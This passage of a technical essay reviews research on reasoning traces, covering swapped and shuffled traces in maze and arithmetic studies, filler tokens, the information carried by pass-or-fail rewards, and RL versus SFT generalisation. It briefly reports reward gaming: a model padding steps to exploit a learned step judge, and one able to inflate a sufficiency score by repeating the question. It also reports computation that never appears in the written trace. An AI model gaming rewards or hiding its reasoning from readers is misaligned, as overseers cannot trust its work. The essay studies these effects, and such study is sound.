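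One model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of its correct paths had valid logs. On harder mazes, a smaller share of correct paths had valid logs. In a smaller experiment with training logs of up to 3,500 tokens, 87.9% of correct paths had valid logs when the log length was within the training range, compared with 51.8% for mazes that required logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens.

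Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the logs between mazes, so each training example paired a maze and its correct path with the search log from a different maze. The table shows the share of mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No log | Correct logs | Swapped logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
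| Randomly placed walls | Same type | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, but they usually matched or beat the models trained on correct logs. Accuracy dipped when only some of the logs were swapped and recovered when all of them were. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern matters more than a meaningful one. Another possible reason is that even an irrelevant log gives the model thousands of extra tokens of computation before it answers.

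The results were different for a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes, with the logs written out in English. On familiar mazes, it solved 99.7% when trained without logs, 100% with correct logs and 98.0% with swapped logs. On a less familiar type, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Correct logs helped, and swapped logs did no better than none. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main findings, because the model trained on swapped logs far outperformed the untrained one, which solved about 1%. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the swapped logs from what the model learned from the correct paths.

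### School mathematics with checkable steps

Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar test in September 2026 on iGSM, a generator of synthetic grade-school problems. A typical problem is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh, given how many manatees live in each marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has. The generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check the whole derivation. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, and 21 + 18 gives 16.

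The models had 124 million parameters. The researchers trained them from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
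| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Models trained on swapped traces scored 81.7% overall, but their accuracy fell sharply as problems got harder. They solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. Beyond 15 operations they scored 16 to 17%, when always answering zero would score about 15%. (Zero is a common answer because it carries through every multiplication.) They also did slightly worse than a model that wrote no trace, so there is no evidence that the swapped traces helped.

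Puduppully and colleagues suggest why irrelevant traces still worked on new mazes but not on harder arithmetic. The new mazes had a different layout but the same grid size, whereas the harder iGSM problems required longer chains of calculation. This accounts for the collapse on difficult problems, but not for why swapped logs were so much better than no logs on familiar mazes.

The shuffled traces are better evidence that an invalid trace can be useful. The researchers replaced the opening sentences of each trace with the same tokens in random order, and the models learned to write jumbled openings themselves. None of their traces passed the checker. Shuffling 10% of the sentences barely reduced accuracy, and with 30% shuffled the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% without a trace. However, the jumbled block still contained all the names and numbers, and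 the sentences after it were intact, so the trace carried a lot of information about the problem even though it was not a valid derivation.

Invalid traces also appeared when all the training traces were correct. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% at 23. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 broke the required format. Another 234 had a step that used the wrong quantity but still got the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values, so we expect fewer of them in ordinary arithmetic.

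A trace can also make a model seem to plan more than it does. Earlier work on iGSM treated short solutions as a sign that a model selects the quantities it needs in advance. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity, including unnecessary ones. On problems with 15 operations, 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on minimal traces. Whether a model included unnecessary steps depended largely on whether its training traces did.

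The iGSM and maze models described so far show that a trace can be useful without being valid. But they all learned from a supervised loss, most of them from scratch, so they are not evidence that RLVR produces invalid traces.

### Validity under outcome rewards

The maze study partly tested RLVR by continuing to train its models with GRPO, rewarding only the final path. The model trained on loop-free corridors improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on familiar mazes, and the share of its correct paths with valid logs stayed near 98%. The model trained on random walls improved much more, from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Solutions with both a correct path and a valid log therefore fell from about 46% of all attempts to 39%, so GRPO did more than add new solutions with invalid logs.

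GRPO also raised the model trained on swapped corridor logs from 83.3% to 99.5%, although the model never wrote a valid log. We would expect this from a reward that ignores the log. Logs can stay valid, become valid less often or never be valid, depending on where the model starts and which changes happen to improve its paths.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision by training a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K word problems. For process supervision, they used SFT on human solutions, which show every step. For outcome supervision, they used the STaR procedure, keeping the model's own solutions if the final answer was right. At test time, each model gave its most common answer from 96 attempts.

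The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision. But when people examined the reasoning behind correct answers, they found mistakes in 11.4% of the process-supervised traces and 19.8% of the outcome-supervised ones. In one outcome-supervised trace, the model reached the correct answer of 12 face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

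The raters often disagreed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If both raters had to mark a trace as wrong, the error rate was 7.9% with outcome supervision and 4.8% without it. If one rater was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%. Adding outcome training after SFT reduced wrong answers to 20.2% but did not significantly change trace errors, which were 12.1%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict only whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human judgments of those steps 85% of the time but with the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time, apparently because recognising a bad step was easier than working out the answer. Reinforcement learning against this reward model gave a trace error rate of 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for training directly on final answers. In both cases, a reward model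 chose among the attempts.

Labels for final answers can therefore teach a reward model to judge steps, but the researchers warn that this may only be true in mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. They also did reinforcement learning by repeatedly fine-tuning on selected solutions, so the result may not hold for GRPO, which uses negative weights. A more recent method, *VeriLogic* (2026), has the model express its logical reasoning as intermediate judgments and proofs that a program can check. It rewards the individual reasoning paths as well as the overall result.

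### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Even a valid trace can be irrelevant to the answer, as in the second row of the bakery table. One test is to remove parts of the trace and see whether the answer changes. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had little causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

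Those steps can still be useful. If a model checks its work and finds no mistake, deleting the check leaves the answer unchanged, but checking might correct an error in another attempt. Cutting a trace short can also reduce accuracy more than deleting scattered steps, as the large drop in Jose's truncation test suggests.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how this dependence changes during RLVR. They stop a trace of T tokens after its first k tokens and record the probability pₖ that the model then gives to its eventual answer. Causal importance is the average distance between pₖ and its value after the complete trace:

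CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between the two yes-or-no distributions that these probabilities define. If a model gives 73 a probability of 0.95 before it writes anything about the bakery, and the probability stays near there, its score is close to 0. If the probability becomes high only near the end, the score is much higher.

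Their other measure, sufficiency, uses a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, as the reader. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, and the model predicts it from the remaining text. The trace counts as sufficient if the model predicts the same answer with and without the original question. This test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing.

The main experiment used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzles and other reasoning tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a matrix puzzle, the model answered more accurately while its traces shrank to vague plans that did not carry out the operations.

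A comparison with models trained to answer immediately suggests why. These models did about as well as models that wrote a trace on tasks where both measures ended low, but writing a trace added about 18 percentage points on tasks where at least one measure ended high. Much of the useless text was therefore on tasks the model could learn without reasoning in words. This fits *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which reviewed more than 100 papers, ran new tests on 14 models, and found that written reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and logic.

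But low dependence on the trace did not always mean that reasoning could not help. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures were near zero and, before RLVR, fine-tuned the model on a few traces from the stronger model o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With 64 demonstrations, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of RLVR, compared with 0.05 without any. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without any demonstrations to between 50% and 63% with larger sets of them. On these tasks, RLVR alone had produced a worse solution, apparently because the model seldom wrote a useful trace that the reward could reinforce.

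Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency directly also improved both, without reducing accuracy or requiring demonstrations. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its trace, but the improvement remained when the researchers deleted such repetitions before measuring sufficiency.

### Filler tokens

The row of dots in the bakery table represents a real experimental technique, in which researchers insert meaningless filler tokens between a question and its answer. Because these tokens contain no reasoning, any improvement must come from the extra computation.

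Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a model with 34 million parameters on a problem called 3SUM. Given a list of short digit strings, the model had to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carried digits. With dots before the answer, the model reached 100% accuracy. Without them, it failed on the longer lists, even with five times as many training steps.

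3SUM suits dots because its parts are independent. The model can add a different pair of strings at each dot, then search for a third string to match. However, it learned to use dots only when it also trained on written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. Solutions in which later steps used earlier results did not teach it to use dots.

Dots can't replace a long chain of dependent steps. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. More dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but a result from the last layer at one dot cannot return to the first layer at the next. When the model writes a result down, it reads that result back as input. It can write 168, for example, and then use all its layers to compute 168 − 95.

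Pfau and colleagues express this limit in terms of TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A transformer with filler tokens can still solve only problems in this class, even if the number of filler tokens grows polynomially with the input's length. A sufficiently long written trace can let it solve problems outside the class. Researchers believe that TC⁰ excludes tasks such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network.

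Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens, but newer models benefit from them without any special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler improved Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems it had to answer immediately.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains on some tasks. DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2.5, which has had reasoning training, was tested with its usual reasoning switched off and improved from 31% to 46% on the equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less.

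The researchers could also recover the intermediate results from the models' internal activity at the filler tokens in 82% to 94% of cases, without knowing the correct values. Copying that activity from one problem into another made the first problem's answer much more likely, so the models were using those results. Anyone with access to the models' internals could therefore examine the computation, even though the text was completely unfaithful to it.

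When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the same equations, each intermediate value appeared inside the model just before it wrote that value. When it wrote dots instead, the values appeared in the same pattern as when it answered immediately, but spread over more positions. This is good evidence that written steps can track a model's computation, at least on simple equations where the researchers prescribed the format of the steps.

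### Two readings of the evidence

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a coauthor of both the maze and the iGSM studies, thinks that a trace prompts a model without recording its reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe traces as learned additions to the prompt. For a task T, training finds an addition A such that

P(correct answer | T and A) > P(correct answer | T)

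This inequality can hold even if A means nothing to a person. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces can have a readable meaning, but argue that this meaning may just reflect the human writing in the training data. They present the prompting theory as speculative.

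There is also evidence from pretrained models that reasoning traces don't have to be correct to be useful for training. In a question-answering experiment with Llama and Qwen models, fine-tuning on incorrect traces with correct answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct traces. In another study, people who saw a model's trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. This is a good reason not to show users a trace as proof of an answer, whichever theory is correct.

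Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, telling Quanta that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed critical papers from the summer of 2025. One of them, by researchers at Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, which Bubeck attributed to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. His reply to the Apple paper therefore concerned accuracy, not whether the traces were valid, and it did not address the maze study. But the other researchers Quanta interviewed, including critics, agreed that failures in small open models may not occur in the newest systems.

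Kambhampati's account explains why swapped maze logs worked, why dots helped, and why accuracy rose while validity fell in some GRPO runs. It is harder to reconcile with the cases where content mattered. Swapped traces did not help on the harder iGSM problems, and correct logs gave Qwen3-8B a clear advantage on unfamiliar mazes. A defender could reply that relevant steps are the best additions to a prompt, but the theory would then predict little that an ordinary account of reasoning does not.

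Bubeck's side can more easily explain those cases and the written equations in DeepSeek V3. His side is also right that results from a model with 124 million parameters are weak evidence about one that can produce a long original proof. Such a proof probably needs intermediate results that the model can read back. But as Puduppully and colleagues point out, a trace can be necessary and still contain errors. An impressive answer is also not evidence that the trace behind it is faithful. Bubeck cited the published reasoning behind a 2026 OpenAI proof as evidence, but the text the company released was a rewritten summary.

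The objection that the models are outdated also doesn't fit the filler-token results. The older models showed no effect from filler tokens, while newer and much larger ones can do useful computation that never appears in their text.

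## How much can a model learn from one reward per attempt?

A pass-or-fail reward gives a model at most one bit of information per attempt on average, however long the attempt is. A demonstration of the same length can carry hundreds or thousands of bits, but many of them describe wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A model that already solves some problems may also need very little information to solve many more. The limit matters most when the model rarely succeeds, because nearly every attempt is then an expected failure, which provides little information.

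### Counting the bits

An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a coin toss carries one bit and a rarer event carries more. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average information in the verifier's verdict is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure | Average bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
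| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.0014 | 0.01 |

A success rate of 99% also gives an average of 0.08 bits, because failure is then the rare event.

In SFT, each demonstrated token provides −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that this averages around 1 bit per token for typical datasets. A 500-token solution would then provide about 500 bits, while a pass/fail reward for a 500-token rollout provides at most 1.

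An RLVR update carries only one bit of information about which answers the verifier accepts, even though it can change billions of parameters at once. The update is the rollout's gradient, ∇ log π(y), multiplied by its advantage. The model wrote the rollout without access to the stored answer, so the gradient contains none of this information. That information comes only from the advantage, and multiplying the advantage by the gradient cannot add to it.

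*sft v rl* (2025), an essay that works through these arguments, shows that the count is often lower still for groups of rollouts. Suppose a problem has one right answer, and its rollouts end in M different answers. Either one of them is right or none is, so the verdicts can form only M + 1 patterns and carry at most log₂(M + 1) bits. The four attempts at the bakery problem ended in three different answers (73, 73, 63 and 168), so their verdicts carry at most 2 bits.

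Thinking Machines Lab used the simpler count of one bit per rollout. Its training run on MATH had about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would give at most 5.3 million bits, leaving aside its format reward. With the formula for groups, the 32 rollouts for each problem carry at most log₂ 33 bits, or about 5, which would reduce the MATH figure to about 50,000. By comparison, 10,000 demonstrations of 500 tokens each would contain about 5 million bits.

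### How small an update is enough?

If RLVR provides so little information, a small change to the model should be able to store it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's original parameters and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each weight matrix. Training changes only these thin matrices. The rank is their width, so the smallest adapter, rank 1, has a single column and a single row for each weight matrix.

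A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, or 0.04% of the model's total. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this adapter could store about 6 million bits, almost 20 times the 320,000 bits in the MATH run.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the prediction with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and MATH, and with Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. Rank-1 adapters performed as well as full training when each method used a suitable learning rate. After training on DeepMath, the two methods also performed equally well on AIME problems that the models had not trained on. In SFT, however, small adapters fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide based on the study, reports the same result for reinforcement learning with a third model, SmolLM3-3B,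 over 500 steps.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues at Meta then tried far smaller updates in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They fixed almost everything about the adapter in advance and shared a few trainable numbers across the model's layers. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes, or 208 bits) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. SFT reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO.

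Some of the 15-point gain may not reflect better mathematical ability. The paper also lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before training, taken from earlier work, so the result evidently depends on details such as the prompt. But the gains extended beyond GSM8K. In a separate run on harder problems, training 13 parameters raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all parameters were trained.

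The methods for solving thousands of different problems could hardly fit into 208 bits, so the model must have known most of them already. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may have mainly changed the model's style, for example by making its solutions longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the experiments were in mathematics.

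Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the stored information directly. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with SFT and with GRPO. At equal accuracy, SFT had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO. They also planted secret numbers in the answers to some training examples. SFT stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none, because the model rarely wrote a secret by chance and so was almost never rewarded for one. The tasks were simple, but this is more direct evidence than the other adapter experiments, which measure accuracy rather than stored information.

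### Why the adapter results are not proof

These results fit the counting argument but don't prove it, because a small update would also be enough if the model already had most of the ability it needed, regardless of how much information the reward carried.

In a 2026 Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B using GRPO with three different rewards: a verdict on the final answer, a score for each step, and a stronger model's rating of each token. A rank-1 adapter did as well as full training with all three. If the amount of information determined the necessary rank, the more detailed rewards should have required larger adapters.

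This weakens the inference from adapter size to the amount of information learned, but doesn't refute the count. Each run had only 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter for a model of similar size stored about 2.3 million bits, so even a reward for every token may not have provided enough information to fill it.

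Adapters also differ in ways other than capacity. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B once with each of eight adapter sizes. The model scored 79.3% on difficult DeepMath problems at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. The likely cause of the failure at rank 128 is unstable training, since Thinking Machines Lab found that large adapters worked well with a suitable learning rate. A lack of capacity cannot explain it, because smaller adapters scored far higher.

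### Rare successes and richer rewards

The reward provides one bit or less per attempt on average, but a rare success can provide much more. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, a success provides about 20 bits and arguably should change the model more than a success on an easy problem. But the model would need about a million rollouts to find it. A demonstration provides those 20 bits immediately, but only if someone else has already found the solution.

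The standard policy gradient maximises the success rate p itself, so it doesn't give rare successes this extra weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising log p instead, just as SFT maximises the log probability of tokens. Since ∇ log p = ∇p / p, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time.

This method (MaxRL) divides each rollout's advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one correct rollout in eight, the success gets a weight of +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. With four correct, the weights are +1 and −1 under both methods. In mathematics, the paper reports that models trained with MaxRL use repeated attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as those trained with GRPO. *ANCORA* (2026) found no large or consistent difference between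 the two divisors, although its early runs were not a controlled comparison. The choice of divisor changes how strongly the model responds to a verdict but doesn't add information to the verdict.

The limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards, not to all reinforcement learning, because more detailed rewards can carry more information. If the reward is the share of ten unit tests that a program passes, it has 11 possible values and can carry up to about 3.5 bits. A yes-or-no reward for every token could in theory carry one bit per token. Thinking Machines Lab notes that algorithms which learn to predict their environment might get more information from each attempt than policy gradients do.

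But more information helps only if it is about whether the attempt succeeded. In Gernitis's experiment, a learned judge scored individual steps without access to the right answer. Training on these scores raised accuracy from about 38% to a peak of 48%, but accuracy then fell to zero as the model learned to keep adding steps until it ran out of room to answer. Rewarding the model for a correct final answer provided the least information but produced the highest accuracy, 52%.

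### Few bits, but relevant ones

Much of the information in a demonstration is irrelevant to whether the answer is right. A solution to the bakery problem could begin with "14 × 12 = 168" or with "The baker makes 168 rolls", and SFT would use bits to teach the model which one this author chose. Morris and colleagues argue that RLVR separates relevant from irrelevant features more cleanly. Across many fresh rollouts, features that affect success are correlated with the reward, while the effects of the others cancel out. A demonstration has no reward attached, so SFT can't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones.

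A more speculative version of this idea would explain why RLVR can work so quickly. Reinforcement learning sometimes improves a language model noticeably within ten steps, when the rewards have provided very little information. Under this explanation, those few bits are enough because they all concern the result that developers want. Next-token prediction provides far more bits, but the useful ones are mixed in with many small updates towards particular wording. The explanation also requires a strong base model that needs only a small change. Learning a language from scratch would take far more information than pass-or-fail rewards could supply.

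The explanation is plausible for SFT on other people's solutions. Its proponents also use it to explain why SFT on the model's own correct answers usually works less well than RLVR, but it is weaker there. When those answers are freshly sampled, both methods make the same average update, so the difference must come from something else. The reward for a single rollout also contains noise, because relevant and irrelevant features separate only on average over many rollouts.

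### When checking is easier than producing

RLHF poses a similar puzzle. Developers could train a language model directly on people's comparisons, but they usually get better results by first training a reward model on them. This extra stage cannot add information, because the reward model learns from the same comparisons and the language model's own samples contain no new human judgments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that under idealised conditions both methods produce the same policy.

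Their experiments compared the two routes by training models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and optimisation method for both. In the reinforcement-learning route, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and training favoured the best over the worst. This route had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than direct training, as judged by GPT-4o. Nearly tripling the number of posts hardly changed its results, so extra samples alone probably don't explain the advantage.

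Swamy and colleagues attribute it to a generation-verification gap, which exists when checking an answer is simpler than producing one. A path through a maze, for example, is correct if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but a policy for solving the maze has to choose the right direction at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple checking rule from relatively few examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while direct training has to search the much larger set of all possible policies.

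If this is right, the advantage should vanish when checking an answer is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge. The advantage shrank to at most about one percentage point. They then scored full summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. Anyone who knows the reference well enough to compute this score can copy it, and reinforcement learning gave no advantage. These results support the theory well, although each test also changed other features of the task.

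Swamy and colleagues had to learn the reward from limited data, whereas RLVR starts with a verifier and doesn't need to learn a simple rule for checking. The verifier's verdicts also add new information, since they depend on stored answers that the model has not seen. Swamy and colleagues expect similar arguments to hold for verifiers, and the argument about a smaller search seems to carry over. The bakery verifier requires only that an attempt end in 73, whereas a demonstration specifies every token.

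### Compute and the starting success rate

Even a highly relevant reward provides little information per token when rollouts are long. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. A 10,000-token rollout provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. For a million-token rollout, the difference is a factor of 3 million. The essay notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are much more valuable than others.

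Small adapters only slightly reduce the computation required. They save about a third of the computation in each training pass, because the frozen parameters need no gradients of their own, but the model still has to generate every rollout.

A model with a low success rate needs more tokens to learn one bit from its rewards. With 10,000-token rollouts, one bit takes 10,000 tokens at a success rate of 50%, about 124,000 at 1%, and nearly 900,000 at 0.1%. The model also improves more slowly. In a mathematical model from *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the success rate p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) if all problems have equal weight. Going from 0.1% to 1% then takes about as many training steps as going from 10% to 53%. The early steps also need more rollouts to be informative, because finding one success takes 1/p attempts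 on average.

RLVR therefore works best when the model already solves a reasonable share of the problems. Developers commonly keep problems with success rates between 20% and 80%, so each rollout carries at least 0.72 bits on average. For harder problems, they can first raise the success rate with demonstrations or further pretraining on similar material, or start with easier versions.

If the model never succeeds, the reward provides no information, however much computation developers use. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, finding one success with 10,000-token rollouts would take about 10 billion tokens, so even an expensive human demonstration would probably be cheaper.

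## Which method generalises better, and which forgets less?

In most direct comparisons, models trained with reinforcement learning have handled new versions of a task better than models trained with SFT, and have lost fewer of their earlier skills. Much of the difference comes from the examples that developers use for SFT. SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning when the examples are varied and resemble what the model would write anyway. But the best examples have often come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

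### A card game with changed rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model gets four cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and makes 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets and chooses which way to go at each step.

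The rules changed between training and testing. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The navigation training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule. In separate tests, the rules stayed the same but the images changed. A model trained on black cards had to read red ones, and a model trained on routes in New York had to navigate other cities.

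Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation.

| Change in the test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game (text), new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game (images), new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation (text), new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation (images), new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
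| Card game (images), new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation (images), new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In all six tests, SFT lowered performance and reinforcement learning raised it. However, the gains on new card values were only 3 to 4 points, and they depended on unusually helpful feedback from the verifier, which included what was wrong with an answer, and on the model being able to try again. In the text version, ten rounds of checking added 6.0 points under the new rule, while a single round added 0.5 points with the same amount of computation. Ordinary RLVR, with one pass-or-fail result per attempt, is closer to the single round.

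Reinforcement learning also failed completely without SFT. The original Llama model wrote long, rambling responses to the card game, so the verifier could not extract any answers to reward. A short period of SFT fixed the format. But when too much SFT made a model overfit to the old rule, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new one.

### Why the fine-tuned models ignored the new rule

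In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and tested the models with new names for the four moves, such as "1" for up. After SFT on a fixed prompt, the models succeeded 92% to 98% of the time with the familiar names but never with the new ones.

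To find out why, Lin and colleagues showed the models a new rule but scored their answers by the old one. Success in Sokoban returned to at least 90%. In the card game, the Llama model scored 68%, compared with 71% on ordinary training-style problems. The models could still solve the problems, but were doing so under the old rule. We would expect this from the SFT loss, because if every training prompt states the same rule, a model that ignores the rule gets just as low a loss as one that follows it.

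Lin and colleagues remedied this by varying the rule during training. In other runs, they also replaced bare answers with reasoning traces. The table shows the Llama model's results in the card game.

| Training | Familiar rule | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
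| SFT on reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varying the rules alone helped when the picture cards took a small value, but barely helped when they took values above 10, which the model had not seen in training. Reasoning traces solved most of that problem. In Sokoban, traces alone were not enough, and the Llama model scored at most 43% with renamed moves until training also varied the names. With both changes, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on every test except the Llama model's five-card games.

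These results refute the idea that SFT can only memorise. They are weaker evidence that SFT could replace reinforcement learning, because the reasoning traces came from a Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The reinforcement-learning baseline was also poor in Sokoban, where the Llama model reached only 43% even with the familiar names.

### Reported gains and measurement noise

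Some of the apparent advantages of reinforcement learning in mathematics were too small to measure reliably. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models under standard conditions. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Rerunning a model with a different random seed could change its score by up to 15 points, and changing only the hardware could change it by up to 8. For the AIME, Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore averaged ten runs per model.

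In a retest, most models trained with reinforcement learning from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 showed no statistically significant improvement over it. The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for one model disappeared. DeepScaleR was the only clear success, improving from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

Reinforcement learning helped base models more, but the gains did not always carry over to a newer exam. Gains from SFT on R1's reasoning traces carried over better, as two of the retested models show.

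| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | SFT on R1's traces | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% |

The retest is good evidence that copying R1 worked better than the small reinforcement-learning runs of early 2025. It does not isolate the training method, so it does not establish Hochlehnert and colleagues' broader conclusion that SFT generalises better and that reinforcement learning is prone to overfitting. OpenThinker learned from R1, a much stronger model that had been through extensive reinforcement learning. It could also write up to 32,768 tokens per problem, while Oat-Zero was built on a mathematics model with a limit of 4,096, a serious handicap on hard exam questions.

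### Which examples SFT trains on

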